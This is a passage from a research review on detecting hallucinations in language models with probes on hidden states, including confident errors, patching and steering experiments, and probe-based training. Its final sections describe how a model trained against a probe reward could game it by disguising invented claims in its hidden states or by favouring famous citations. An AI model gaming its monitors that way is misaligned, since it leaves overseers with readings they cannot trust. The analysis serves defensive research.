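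DOIs would make a cleaner experiment than names. The digits of a DOI's serial number carry hardly any style and no topic, and another model can't distinguish correct digits from invented ones unless it has memorised the same DOI. If a probe on the model that wrote the text detected invented serial numbers, but a text classifier and a probe on a second model did not, that result would support the third view in a way that existing experiments don't quite manage.

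### Larger and closed models

The five models studied by Obeso and colleagues date from 2024 or January 2025 and have at most 70 billion parameters. Between the two main models, the probe did better relative to entropy on the larger one. On TriviaQA, entropy scored 0.94 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.84 for the 70-billion-parameter one, while the linear probe scored 0.92 and 0.95. If that trend continued, hidden states would matter more in the largest systems, but the comparison covers only two models, from different releases and on partly different questions. Han and colleagues tested models with up to 405 billion parameters, though on claims in general rather than references.

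Only the developers of the leading commercial models can read those models' hidden states. Anyone else has to run the text through an open model and probe that model instead, which both research groups found workable. However, when Obeso and colleagues did this with their own models, detection got worse as the model that generated the text became larger than the one being probed. If an obscure paper was missing from the open model's training data, the probe can't distinguish a commercial model's correct reference to it from an invented one, but a registry lookup can.

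## Whether probes catch the errors the model itself is confident about

A high AUROC over all of a model's errors can hide failure on the confident ones. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and hesitates over 80 of them. A probe separates these 80 from the model's right answers with an AUROC of 0.95, but does no better than chance on the 20 confident errors. AUROC averages over pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the pooled figure is the weighted average of the two:

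$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.86.$$

That looks like a good result, close to the 0.886 that Naboulsi's probe scored on citations. But token entropy or repeated sampling would also expose many of the 80 hesitant errors, and the probe would miss most of the 20 confident ones, where a developer needs it most. If its scores on those 20 were random, a threshold that flags 10% of right answers would catch about two of them.

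### Comparing answers at equal confidence

A better test compares wrong answers only with right answers that have the same output confidence. Suppose the same model also gives 100 right answers, divided as follows.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 30 | 80 |
| Confident | 70 | 20 |

A probe that detects only hesitation would correctly rank the 56% of pairs in which the wrong answer is hesitant and the right one is confident. It would tie on another 38%, where both answers have the same confidence. Ties count as half, so its AUROC would be 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75. Within either row of the table, every pair would be a tie and the AUROC would be 0.50, because this probe adds nothing to output confidence.

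Answers that match on one measure of confidence can still differ on another. If a researcher selects answers on which repeated samples agree, the token probabilities of those answers may still vary, and a probe could score well just by decoding those probabilities. So the probe also has to outperform the other output scores on the selected answers, preferably combined in a classifier trained on the same labels as the probe. Outperforming only the score used for selection isn't enough, because that score varies little among the selected answers.

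### Unanimous answers to financial questions

Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, ran this kind of test on three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Each model read an excerpt from a company's financial filing and calculated a figure such as a percentage change. Wang then sampled eight more answers to the same question and counted the first answer as confident if all eight agreed with it.

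On FinQA, a set of about 6,100 such questions, 15% to 23% of the confident answers were wrong. By Wang's counts, confident errors made up 62% of all errors for Qwen3-8B and 44% for Gemma-2-9B, but only 13% for Llama-3.1-8B. A probe's pooled AUROC would therefore be a much weaker measure of how well it catches confident errors in Llama than in Qwen.

Among the confident answers, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best of four output scores (P(True) and three versions of token probability). The probe also beat a trained combination of all four scores by 0.11 to 0.16, so its lead doesn't come only from being trained on labels.

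Some of the 0.68 to 0.77 may come from the text rather than anything the model has learned. In a pilot with 800 questions, Wang trained the same probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, and it still scored 0.625. That is a better baseline than 0.5, although it covers all answers, not just confident ones.

A probe that read the hidden state before the model wrote anything kept most of the advantage, and reading the answer added at most 0.04. The probe therefore seems mainly to detect questions the model is likely to get wrong. This is useful for deciding which answers a person should check, but it is weaker evidence that the hidden states mark a particular answer as wrong.

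Unanimity over eight samples is also a fairly loose standard for confidence. A model that gives an answer 90% of the time will repeat it in all eight samples 43% of the time, since $0.9^8 = 0.43$. More samples would therefore have shown that the model was uncertain about some of its "confident" answers, and the probe may be detecting that uncertainty.

On a second set of financial questions, TAT-QA, the probe's lead among confident answers was smaller, at 0.06 to 0.12. Training a probe on one set and testing it on the other lowered its AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16, even though both sets consist of questions about company filings.

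The errors in Wang's study also differ from fabricated references because the models had been given the relevant document. The probe's advantage was largest when a model chose the right numbers but applied the wrong operation or got the sign wrong. Inventing a DOI doesn't involve a calculation, so the result may not apply to fabricated references.

### Errors on facts the model can recall

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorted errors by whether the model can recall the right answer and whether it is certain of the wrong one. An earlier paper led by Simhi, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), had reported high-certainty errors on facts that models know. According to Wang's summary, it argued that methods based on uncertainty mostly fail on these errors.

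Simhi and colleagues tested what three base models knew by asking each model every general-knowledge question six times. A model that was right all six times counted as knowing the answer, and one that was wrong all six times counted as not knowing it. They left out questions with mixed results, which made up less than 6%.

They then changed the prompt, for example by adding an instruction to be accurate or by imitating a real user's request. With these changes, the models got 4% to 14% of the known answers wrong. Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when instructed to give truthful and accurate responses.

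To check the sorting, the researchers shifted the hidden states in the direction from wrong answers towards right ones. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts and 5% to 7% of the errors on unknown ones. The difference supports the sorting, though most errors of both kinds remained.

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the first token's probability, by its lead over the next most probable token, and by semantic entropy. They set each cut-off where it best separated wrong answers from right ones. Depending on the model, the measure and the question set, certainty was above the cut-off for 9% to 43% of the errors on known facts. With realistic prompts, these high-certainty errors make up at most roughly 5% of a model's answers to questions whose answers it knows.

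These errors tended to recur under different prompts, so they don't look like random noise. For Mistral on the Natural Questions dataset, with certainty measured by token probability, the sets of high-certainty errors under two prompts overlapped by 41% on average, compared with 14% for random sets of errors of the same size.

The researchers then compared several ways of making a model abstain when it is wrong. Their CM-Score is the share of confident errors on known facts that a method catches. Methods based on sampling or entropy did well on errors in general but much worse on this group, and special prompts did worst. An ordinary linear probe did only slightly worse on confident errors than on errors in general. A probe trained on a set that deliberately over-represented confident errors did best, by 1 to 5 percentage points.

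This is encouraging for probes, but the CM-Score doesn't test whether they can tell errors from right answers at equal confidence. It counts only the errors a method catches, not the right answers it rejects, so a method that always abstained would get a perfect score. Simhi and colleagues report accuracy on right answers in general, but a developer would want to know how many *certain* right answers the probe rejects. The comparison also puts certainty-based methods at a disadvantage, because the researchers chose errors the model made with high certainty.

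A more basic problem with applying the result to fabricated references is that Simhi and colleagues tested detection of confident errors mainly on facts the model knows. A model that invents a DOI usually has no correct DOI to recall, so its error is what they call an uninformed guess, in which the model is certain without having the knowledge.

### False passages in the prompt

False text in the prompt can also make a model confidently wrong. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) took 3,000 questions with supporting passages and used a language model to rewrite the passages to include plausible false claims. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each question 15 times with no passage, 15 times with the correct passage and 15 times with the false one.

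The false passages often turned consistently right answers into consistently wrong ones. Uncertainty should ideally rise when a passage contradicts what the model has learned, but in all three models it stayed low or fell, most clearly in Gemma3-12B.

Their measure of uncertainty differs from token entropy. It uses the $K$ highest raw scores for the next token, $a_1, \dots, a_K$:

$$\text{uncertainty} = \frac{K}{\sum_k (a_k + 1)}.$$

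Higher raw scores count as more evidence and so give lower uncertainty, but the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. With $K = 2$, scores of 20 and 15 give an uncertainty of 0.054, while scores of 30 and 25 give 0.035, although the top token is about 150 times as probable as the other in both cases. A fall in this measure therefore doesn't by itself mean that the model put more probability on its wrong answer. In the paper's example about the US president, the model did put more probability on its wrong answer when the prompt contained a false name, as the top token's lead in raw score over its nearest rival grew from about 5 to about 13.

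Zhou and colleagues tested their probes on other questions, without false passages, so the results don't settle whether hidden states reveal these errors. The table gives the AUROC of a probe that averages the hidden states of selected tokens, alongside the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

| Model | TruthfulQA: log-probability | TruthfulQA: probe | TriviaQA: log-probability | TriviaQA: probe |
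|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar1-9b | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The probe was clearly better on TruthfulQA's misconceptions and about equal on TriviaQA. However, one competing method's score is in doubt. The 2026 version of the paper reports 0.790 for LogTokU, a method based on raw scores, for Gemma on TruthfulQA, which would beat every probe tested there. The earlier version, *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025), reports 0.489, which is about chance.

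A false passage in the prompt is a particularly hard case for a probe, because a model that repeats a false name from the passage retrieves it from context just as it would a true one. The invented package names that Dasu and colleagues put in their programming requests create the same difficulty, and so would a fabricated reference in a document that a user supplies.

### Misconceptions and supplied answers

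*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap between probes and output scores. On TruthfulQA, linear probes had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.94, while P(True), token entropy and semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.64 in four models.

The gap disappears on other datasets. For Qwen2-7B, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 on science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims. A simple detector that compares a hidden state's distance from the average for right answers with its distance from the average for wrong ones scored 0.91 to 0.97. Cho and colleagues therefore say that probes have no general advantage. On errors in general, output confidence can even do better than probes. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), it beat the best probe in six of the seven models with more than 410 million parameters, by as much as 0.157.

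Cho and colleagues attribute the gap on TruthfulQA to models confidently asserting misconceptions, which output scores then reflect. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't establish it. They gave the models right and wrong answers from the dataset and recorded the hidden states as the models processed them. A model might never have produced a particular wrong answer itself, or might have produced it with little confidence. The study therefore tests whether probes can classify supplied answers, without isolating errors on which the model was confident.

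The dataset could also account for some of the gap. A probe scored 0.80 even on the smallest GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters. A model that small stores few of the relevant facts, so the probe may have relied partly on how the answers are worded. TruthfulQA's right answers often deny a popular belief that the wrong answers assert, and a probe could learn that difference without any information about the facts.

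The researchers checked for simpler shortcuts. A probe given only the answer's length scored 0.54, and balancing the lengths of right and wrong answers lowered the main probe's score only slightly. When they reworded the answers, a probe still scored 0.926 on wordings it hadn't seen. But a reworded denial is usually still a denial, so the probe could still use the most obvious shortcut, which is to detect denials. A classifier trained on the text alone would be a stronger check.

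Shifting Qwen2-7B's hidden states along the probe's direction while the model wrote its own answers changed its error rate. Shifting them one way lowered the rate from 56% to 52%, and shifting them the other way raised it to 61%, while random directions had almost no effect. So the direction influences what the model writes. But if it partly represents denial, strengthening it would also lower the error rate here, because the right answers to these questions are so often denials.

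Probes trained only on TruthfulQA scored 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets, about as badly as Naboulsi's truthfulness probe did on citations. Training on several datasets raised the scores to 0.73 to 0.91 in the instruction-tuned models. On HaluEval, a TruthfulQA probe scored below 0.5, while a probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.99. So when a probe is trained and tested on the same dataset, we can't tell from a high score which signal it has found.

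Zhou and colleagues tested probes on answers that the models wrote themselves. On TruthfulQA, the probes scored 0.73 to 0.76, lower than most of the scores on supplied answers. The comparison is rough because the models and methods differ, but it suggests that probes still have some advantage on misconceptions when the answers don't come from the dataset.

### When a probe detects the model's own verdict

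A probe trained to predict whether an answer is right may instead detect whether the model would endorse it. Correctness and endorsement usually agree, so an ordinary test can't show which one the probe detects. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) looked for cases where they disagree.

Lu tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems and questions about actors in films. Each model answered every question eight times. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu chose one of each at random and asked the model whether each was correct. Lu kept only the pairs for which the model gave either "Yes" or "No" a probability of at least 70% on both answers.

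The critical test compares wrong answers that the model endorsed with right answers that it rejected. A probe should score the right answers higher if it detects correctness, and the wrong ones higher if it detects the model's verdict. Lu recorded the hidden states at the end of each answer, before asking for a verdict, so the probe couldn't simply detect the word "Yes".

The simplest probe in the study uses the difference between the average hidden states of right and wrong answers. Lu trained it only on correctness, but its scores followed the model's verdict. When trained on one subject and tested on the other, it favored the wrong answers that the model endorsed in all eight combinations of model and transfer direction, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.87.

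Lu then separated the two influences by averaging over all four combinations of right or wrong and endorsed or rejected. One resulting direction tracks the verdict with correctness held fixed, and the other tracks correctness with the verdict held fixed.

| Test on the conflicting answers | Verdict direction predicts the verdict | Correctness direction predicts correctness |
|---|---|---|
| New questions on the same subject | 0.65–0.92 | 0.22–0.48, except one case above 0.5 |
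| Moving between mathematics and films | 0.57–0.93 | 0.17–0.44 |
| Moving to general knowledge or TruthfulQA | 0.54–0.82 | 0.21–0.49 |

The verdict signal remained after controlling for answer length and probability, and it clearly outperformed random directions. The correctness direction worked only for Llama-3.1-8B on new mathematics problems.

This is a harsher test than comparing answers at equal confidence, because the wrong answers have high self-assessed confidence and the right ones have low. A score below 0.5 doesn't mean that the hidden states contain no information about correctness. Lu's model of the hidden state, leaving out a term that cancels here, is

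$$x = \alpha\, o\, c + \beta\, s\, j + \text{noise},$$

where $o$ is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, $s$ is 1 for an endorsed answer and −1 for a rejected one, and $c$ and $j$ are the directions for correctness and judgement. The average endorsed wrong answer then exceeds the average rejected right one by $2\beta j - 2\alpha c$.

Suppose $c$ and $j$ have length 1 and a dot product of 0.6, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$. Scoring answers along $c$ then puts the endorsed wrong ones ahead by $4 \times 0.6 - 2 = 0.4$. The hidden states still contain information about correctness, and a probe along $c - 0.6j$ would rank the same answers correctly because it has no overlap with the judgement direction $j$. Lu notes that the study doesn't assess nonlinear or task-adapted probes, so a better probe might still find a signal.

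The results therefore show that a probe's transfer between subjects isn't good evidence that it detects truth, since the part that transfers best may be the model's verdict. They may also explain why the probe in the financial study lost some of its accuracy on a second dataset. That probe beat P(True) among confident answers, so it probably picked up information beyond the verdict, and this information may be specific to each kind of task.

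### Which results concern confident errors

The table sorts the studies by whether they test probes on confident errors and compare those errors with equally confident correct answers. It includes Liang and colleagues' low-entropy test, in which a probe trained on less confident answers scored 0.75 and entropy scored 0.54.

| Study | Errors on which it tested probes | Who wrote the answers | Right answers equally confident? |
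|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Unanimous over eight samples | The model | Yes |
| Liang and colleagues | Entropy below 0.1 nats | The model | Yes |
| Simhi and colleagues | Certain, on facts the model knows | The model | No |
| Lu | Endorsed by the model | The model, in the main tests | No, less confident |
| Zhou and colleagues | Errors in general | The model | No |
| Cho and colleagues | Wrong answers in general | The dataset | No |

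Only the first two studies compare the two directly, and they agree fairly well. With an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77, probes find some confident errors that output scores miss, but they rank about a quarter to a third of the pairs wrongly. These AUROCs are similar to the 0.69 that Cheang and colleagues found for associated hallucinations, whose hidden states largely overlap with those of right answers.

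Neither study concerns fabricated references, but the results of Obeso and colleagues allow a rough estimate for names, dates and references in long answers. With thresholds set so that each method flagged 10% of supported entities, entropy caught 30% of the fabricated ones and the linear probe caught 65%. The probe therefore caught at least half of the 70% that entropy missed, because at most 30% could have been caught by both. It wrongly flagged at most 11% of the supported entities that entropy did not flag.

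So a probe can catch many fabricated entities that an entropy filter misses. But the model isn't confident about all the entities that pass the filter, because the threshold was high enough to pass 90% of supported entities, and entropy is often high in long answers even when the model is right. The estimate also depends on automatic labels, and the probe may still be relying on fame or wording.

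The DOI experiment suggested earlier would test confident errors directly if it used only serial numbers to which the model gives nearly the same high probability. Output confidence then couldn't explain a good score by the probe.

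## Whether the model uses the internal difference and can be trained to report it

Researchers test whether a model uses the difference that a probe finds by changing the hidden states and watching the output. If the model does use the difference, training might get the model to act on it more often, for example by leaving a DOI blank. Otherwise, a developer who wants warnings has to run the probe alongside the model.

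### Activation patching

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, and saves the hidden states. They then repeat the wrong run, but at one layer $l$ and one token $t$ they substitute the state saved from the right run:

$$h_{l,t}^{\text{wrong run}} \leftarrow h_{l,t}^{\text{right run}}.$$

The model computes everything after the substitution as usual. If it then gives the right answer, the substituted state contained something that affects the answer. The patch replaces the whole state, so it doesn't show which part mattered. A second patch, using a state from an unrelated run, tests whether any disturbance would have had the same effect.

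### Turning right answers into wrong ones and back

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, which introduced the idea that hallucination is a stable region, used patching on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its 61 prompts included plain factual questions, false premises, and 22 about invented things such as the "Treaty of Borgovia". The model completed each prompt 20 times, and for 27 prompts, at least two completions were right and at least two were wrong. When asked for the capital of Myanmar, for example, it sometimes correctly wrote Naypyidaw but more often wrote Yangon.

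The patching experiments used eight of these 27 prompts, with three trials each, and changed the hidden state just after the first generated token. At the most effective layer, patching a state from a wrong run into a correct one made the answer wrong in 87.5% of trials. The reverse patch corrected a wrong answer in at most 33.3%. Averaged over all 28 layers, the rates were 68.5% and 16.0%. For comparison, sampling again gave a correct answer 10.4% of the time, and patching in a state from a correct answer to a different prompt did so 12.5% of the time. The study concludes that a model starts hallucinating easily but has difficulty recovering.

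The asymmetry is weaker evidence than it looks, because the controls cover only the repairs. The study also compares its corruption rates with the 10.4%, which is a rate of right answers, when it should compare them with how often those runs would have gone wrong without a patch. If only 10.4% of fresh samples were right, as many as 89.6% may have been wrong. The corruption runs already had a first token from a right answer, so they would probably have gone wrong less often than fresh samples, but nobody measured how much less. Part of the asymmetry may arise just because this small model usually gets these prompts wrong.

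The figures are also noisy because each layer had only 24 trials. At layer 20, the same corruption patch succeeded in 87.5% of trials in one run and 58.3% in another.

The study provides little evidence about whether the model stores a warning. Before the first token, the right and wrong runs have identical hidden states, because the prompt is the same and the model hasn't sampled anything yet, so no probe at that point could have predicted which runs would go wrong. After the first token, the states differ because the model has written different words, and the patch partly makes it continue as if it had written the other word. Even at the lowest layer, where the state reflects little beyond the latest token, patching corrupted 66.7% of answers and repaired 25.0%. An early word can evidently commit the model to an answer, but this doesn't show that the model has a warning and ignores it.

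An invented DOI for a nonexistent paper is also a different case, because there may be no correct run to copy from. All 20 completions about the Treaty of Borgovia were wrong.

The study gives one example of a signal that a probe can read but seems to have no effect. In preliminary work, a direction in the hidden states identified hallucinations with about 80% accuracy, but removing it during generation didn't prevent them. The signal reappeared in later computation within two or three steps.

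### Where stated confidence comes from

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that models use an internal signal. The study tested whether a model works out its confidence only when asked for it, or has already done so by the end of its answer. Most of the work used Gemma 3 27B and TriviaQA questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's own answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating.

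The line break is a useful place to look because the hidden state there can't reflect the request that follows, so any confidence signal in it must come from the question and answer.

The researchers took the average difference between hidden states on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. Adding it to the state at the line break raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered that confidence. The same change at the next token had no effect. In a patching test, they replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which reduced the stated confidence to the lowest level. Restoring the original state at the line break recovered part of the lost confidence.

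The restored state could have carried the answer itself rather than a judgement about it. To test this, the researchers copied the line-break state from a question on which the model was unsure into one on which it was confident. The model's stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer hadn't changed. Swaps between two questions on which it was confident had much less effect. This is the strongest of the tests because the copied state came from a different answer, but its confidence level still carried over.

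They also blocked attention from the token that produces the rating to the line break. With a short prompt, this changed about 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% when they blocked attention to a neighbouring token. With a longer prompt, blocking attention to the line break made no difference, probably because the information can also travel through the many tokens in between.

So stated confidence isn't made up on the spot, at least in these models, and it doesn't simply repeat token probability. Six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. But stated confidence was no better than average token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

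### Detecting and correcting wrong answers

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same signal helps a model reject its own mistakes. Gemma answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions. It then saw each answer again, judged it right or wrong, and gave a second answer.

Gemma got 75.5% of the questions right on the first attempt. It endorsed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. By these figures, about 84% of the answers it rejected were wrong. The second attempt raised accuracy to 79.2%.

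Among wrong answers, token probability couldn't predict which ones Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.48). Stated confidence did better, at 0.74, and a probe at the line break after the answer scored 0.96. Over all answers, the probe scored 0.986. The probe's high scores measure how well it predicts Gemma's verdict, not whether the answer is true, and Lu's study was designed to expose confusion between the two. The scores show that Gemma's verdict on an answer is largely settled by the end of that answer, but Gemma endorses most of its wrong answers.

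The causal test used a measure of how well the verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones,

$$d' = z(\text{share of right answers endorsed}) - z(\text{share of wrong answers endorsed}),$$

where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that endorsed both kinds equally often would have a $d'$ of 0. On 1,000 questions, Gemma's was 1.17. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages cut it to 0.09, and restoring the line-break state at layer 30 brought it back to 0.89, or 74% of the loss.

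Wiping out the line-break state alone had almost no effect, because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information. Wiping out that last token's state at layer 27 left $d'$ at 0.82, and wiping out both states left it at 0.31. So the model can use the line-break state when the last token's state is missing. Probes could also predict the verdict from later tokens, but patching those tokens' states restored nothing, so a good probe score there would have been misleading evidence that the model uses them.

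The signal was much weaker for correction. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. A probe predicted which changes would succeed with an AUROC of 0.61, while stated confidence scored 0.52. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe reached 0.77.

Kumaran and colleagues compare the process to human memory, in which a person may fail to recall a name but recognise that a suggested one is wrong. This may explain why errors would be harder to recognise in invented DOIs than in trivia answers. In another test, Gemma judged wrong answers supplied by the researchers, and $d'$ rose from 2.57 for the most plausible ones to 5.08 for unrelated ones. A false serial number is about as plausible as a wrong answer can be. A model that never stored the right number has nothing to compare it with, although it might still detect that the article is unfamiliar.

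### Making the model abstain more often

Abstention depends on confidence too. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned SimpleQA into multiple-choice questions, each with the right answer among the options and an extra option to abstain. They steered Gemma 3 27B by adding a confidence direction to its hidden states. The table gives the results at the two extremes of steering, with the second and third rows calculated from the other two.

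| | Steered towards low confidence | Steered towards high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Answered correctly | 19.8% | 49.9% |
| Answered wrongly | 13.7% | 43.1% |
| Share of attempted answers that were right | 59.2% | 53.7% |

The effect on abstention is large, and in a statistical analysis, a shift of probability from the abstain option to the real answers accounted for about two-thirds of it. This is good evidence that the model's confidence affects whether it answers or abstains.

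However, steering the model to reduce errors also removes many correct answers. Steering from high to low confidence removed answers to 59.5% of the questions, and about half of those answers were right. Accuracy on the remaining questions rose by only 5.5 points. Adding the same vector to every question is close to moving a threshold, because it changes how willing the model is to answer but adds no information about which answers are wrong.

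GPT-4o's own choices were not very selective either. It got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it declined 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right. Yet its token probabilities separated right from wrong answers on such questions with an AUROC of 0.90. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, it would have got about 94% right by answering only the 43.4% of questions on which it was most confident. The instructions warned that some questions might have no correct option, so it may have abstained for reasons other than low confidence. Still, it seems that models could be taught to act much more on information that even their outputs contain.

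### Training a model together with a detector

Unlike recalibrating an output score, probing the hidden states can add information about which answers are wrong. Training can bring that information into the output by changing the model's weights so that the output depends more on a part of the hidden state that previously had little influence on it.

Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026), in *RAGognizer*, attached a small detector to the middle layer of a model and trained the two together. The model answers questions from supplied documents, and the detector gives each token a probability of being unsupported by them. The training minimises

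$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda L_{\text{detect}},$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ is the usual next-token loss, $L_{\text{detect}}$ penalises the detector's mistakes, and $\lambda$ is 1. The second loss adjusts the model's layers below the detector as well as the detector itself, so it pushes hidden states for supported and unsupported tokens apart. In Llama-2-7B, the AUROC for telling them apart rose from 0.79 to 0.90.

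Half of the test questions had no answer in the documents. The refusal rates in the table were calculated from the study's figures for accuracy and overall refusals.

| Model | Training | Hallucination rate | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None added | 57.0% | 36% | 10% |
| Llama-2-7B | Text only | 43.8% | 75% | 58% |
| Llama-2-7B | With detector | 13.3% | 87% | 4% |
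| Qwen3-4B | None added | 5.6% | 87% | 3% |
| Qwen3-4B | With detector | 3.6% | 92% | 1% |

Llama-2-7B's total refusals nearly doubled, from 23% to 45%, but it refused fewer of the questions it could answer. It therefore got better at separating questions it could answer from those it couldn't, rather than just becoming more cautious. Text-only training made the model refuse most answerable questions. The detector may not explain all of this difference, because the text-only version learned from reference answers, whereas a detector has to learn from answers that contain labelled errors.

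Qwen3-4B, a much newer model, improved only a little because it had few errors to remove. The share of well-formed answers from Llama-2-7B fell from 99.9% to 98.4%. Ridder and colleagues didn't check whether either model got worse at other tasks.

The method also works better when a model answers from a document than from memory. All the facts in the training questions postdate May 2024, so the four models that supplied the training answers could not have memorised them. The detector's AUROC fell from at least 0.94 on questions with a document to 0.69 on questions without one. On the questions without a document, the probes of Obeso and colleagues scored 0.72. A request for a DOI from memory is one of these harder cases.

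### A probe as the reward

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every answer, and checking facts by web search is expensive. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to supply the reward instead. They trained Gemma 3 12B on long factual answers of the kind Obeso and colleagues collected.

One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is invented. When the second probe flags a claim, the model has to choose in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and their scores form the main part of the reward. All four probes were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web when judging factual accuracy. Computing rewards with the probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared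 with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini directly.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of that, 35 points came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, after which it made fewer errors in the rest of the text. Another 13 points came from corrected or retracted claims, and only 10 came from a change in what the model writes unaided. Using the same probes and inserted corrections with the untrained model reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%. So a developer could get about half of the benefit without any training, and a model trained this way but used without its probes would keep only a small part of it.

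The monitoring probes caught 56% of the invented claims, and 85% of the claims they flagged were in fact invented. Of the invented claims they caught, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and left 42% unresolved. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell slightly, from 69.2% to 67.2%, and scores on most other benchmarks barely changed. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it hadn't just become vaguer. With inserted corrections, the number fell to 59.1.

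Gemini also graded the final results, using much the same procedure that produced the training labels. If Gemini tends to accept certain false claims, the probes could have learned to accept them too, and neither the reward nor the evaluation would reveal the error. The researchers did audit Gemini's labels by hand.

### Whether training spoils the probe

The main worry about such training is that a model may learn to satisfy the probe instead of becoming more truthful. Suppose the reward for a text $x$ is

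$$r = \sigma(w \cdot h_\theta(x) + b),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights being trained. The model can raise $r$ by writing a more accurate text. It can also change how it represents the same text, so that an invented claim produces the hidden state of a true one. The probe would then stop working as a monitor just when its readings looked best.

Prasad and colleagues blocked the second route by computing $h$ with a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model can affect the reward only through the text it writes. After training, they ran the reward probes on the trained model's own hidden states and used them to choose the best of 32 corrections or retractions. The success rates were essentially the same as with the frozen copy, so the probes still ranked these attempts about as well as before. This is encouraging, but the comparison used one training run of 360 steps, and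 they acknowledge that longer training might give a different result.

The detector in *RAGognizer* creates a different incentive because its loss falls when the model's unsupported tokens are easy to identify, so training does not reward disguising them. But the training deliberately changes what the detector measures, so a high score afterwards is weak evidence of what the original model's hidden states contained. The greater caution that Obeso and colleagues occasionally saw with LoRA probes is a milder example of a detector changing the model it monitors.

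Even with the copy frozen, a model can still find texts that the probe scores wrongly. Rewards computed from text already have this problem. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compared several such rewards and found that they favoured length, format or brevity over factual accuracy. One reward rose with the number of filler claims. For every method that produced long answers, about two-fifths of those answers contained such claims. The study didn't test probes, however, and the success rates that Gemini recorded rose during the Goodfire training, which suggests that the probes there were rewarding something useful.

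When a model is trained on a probe's score for its references, the most likely way for it to exploit the probe is by favoring famous papers. A probe that partly detects how well known a paper is would reward the model for citing famous papers and withdrawing obscure ones, whether or not the obscure ones exist. The fabrication rate would fall, and the number of claims per answer might not change. Detecting this would require looking up the references in a registry and counting the real but little-cited works the model had stopped citing.
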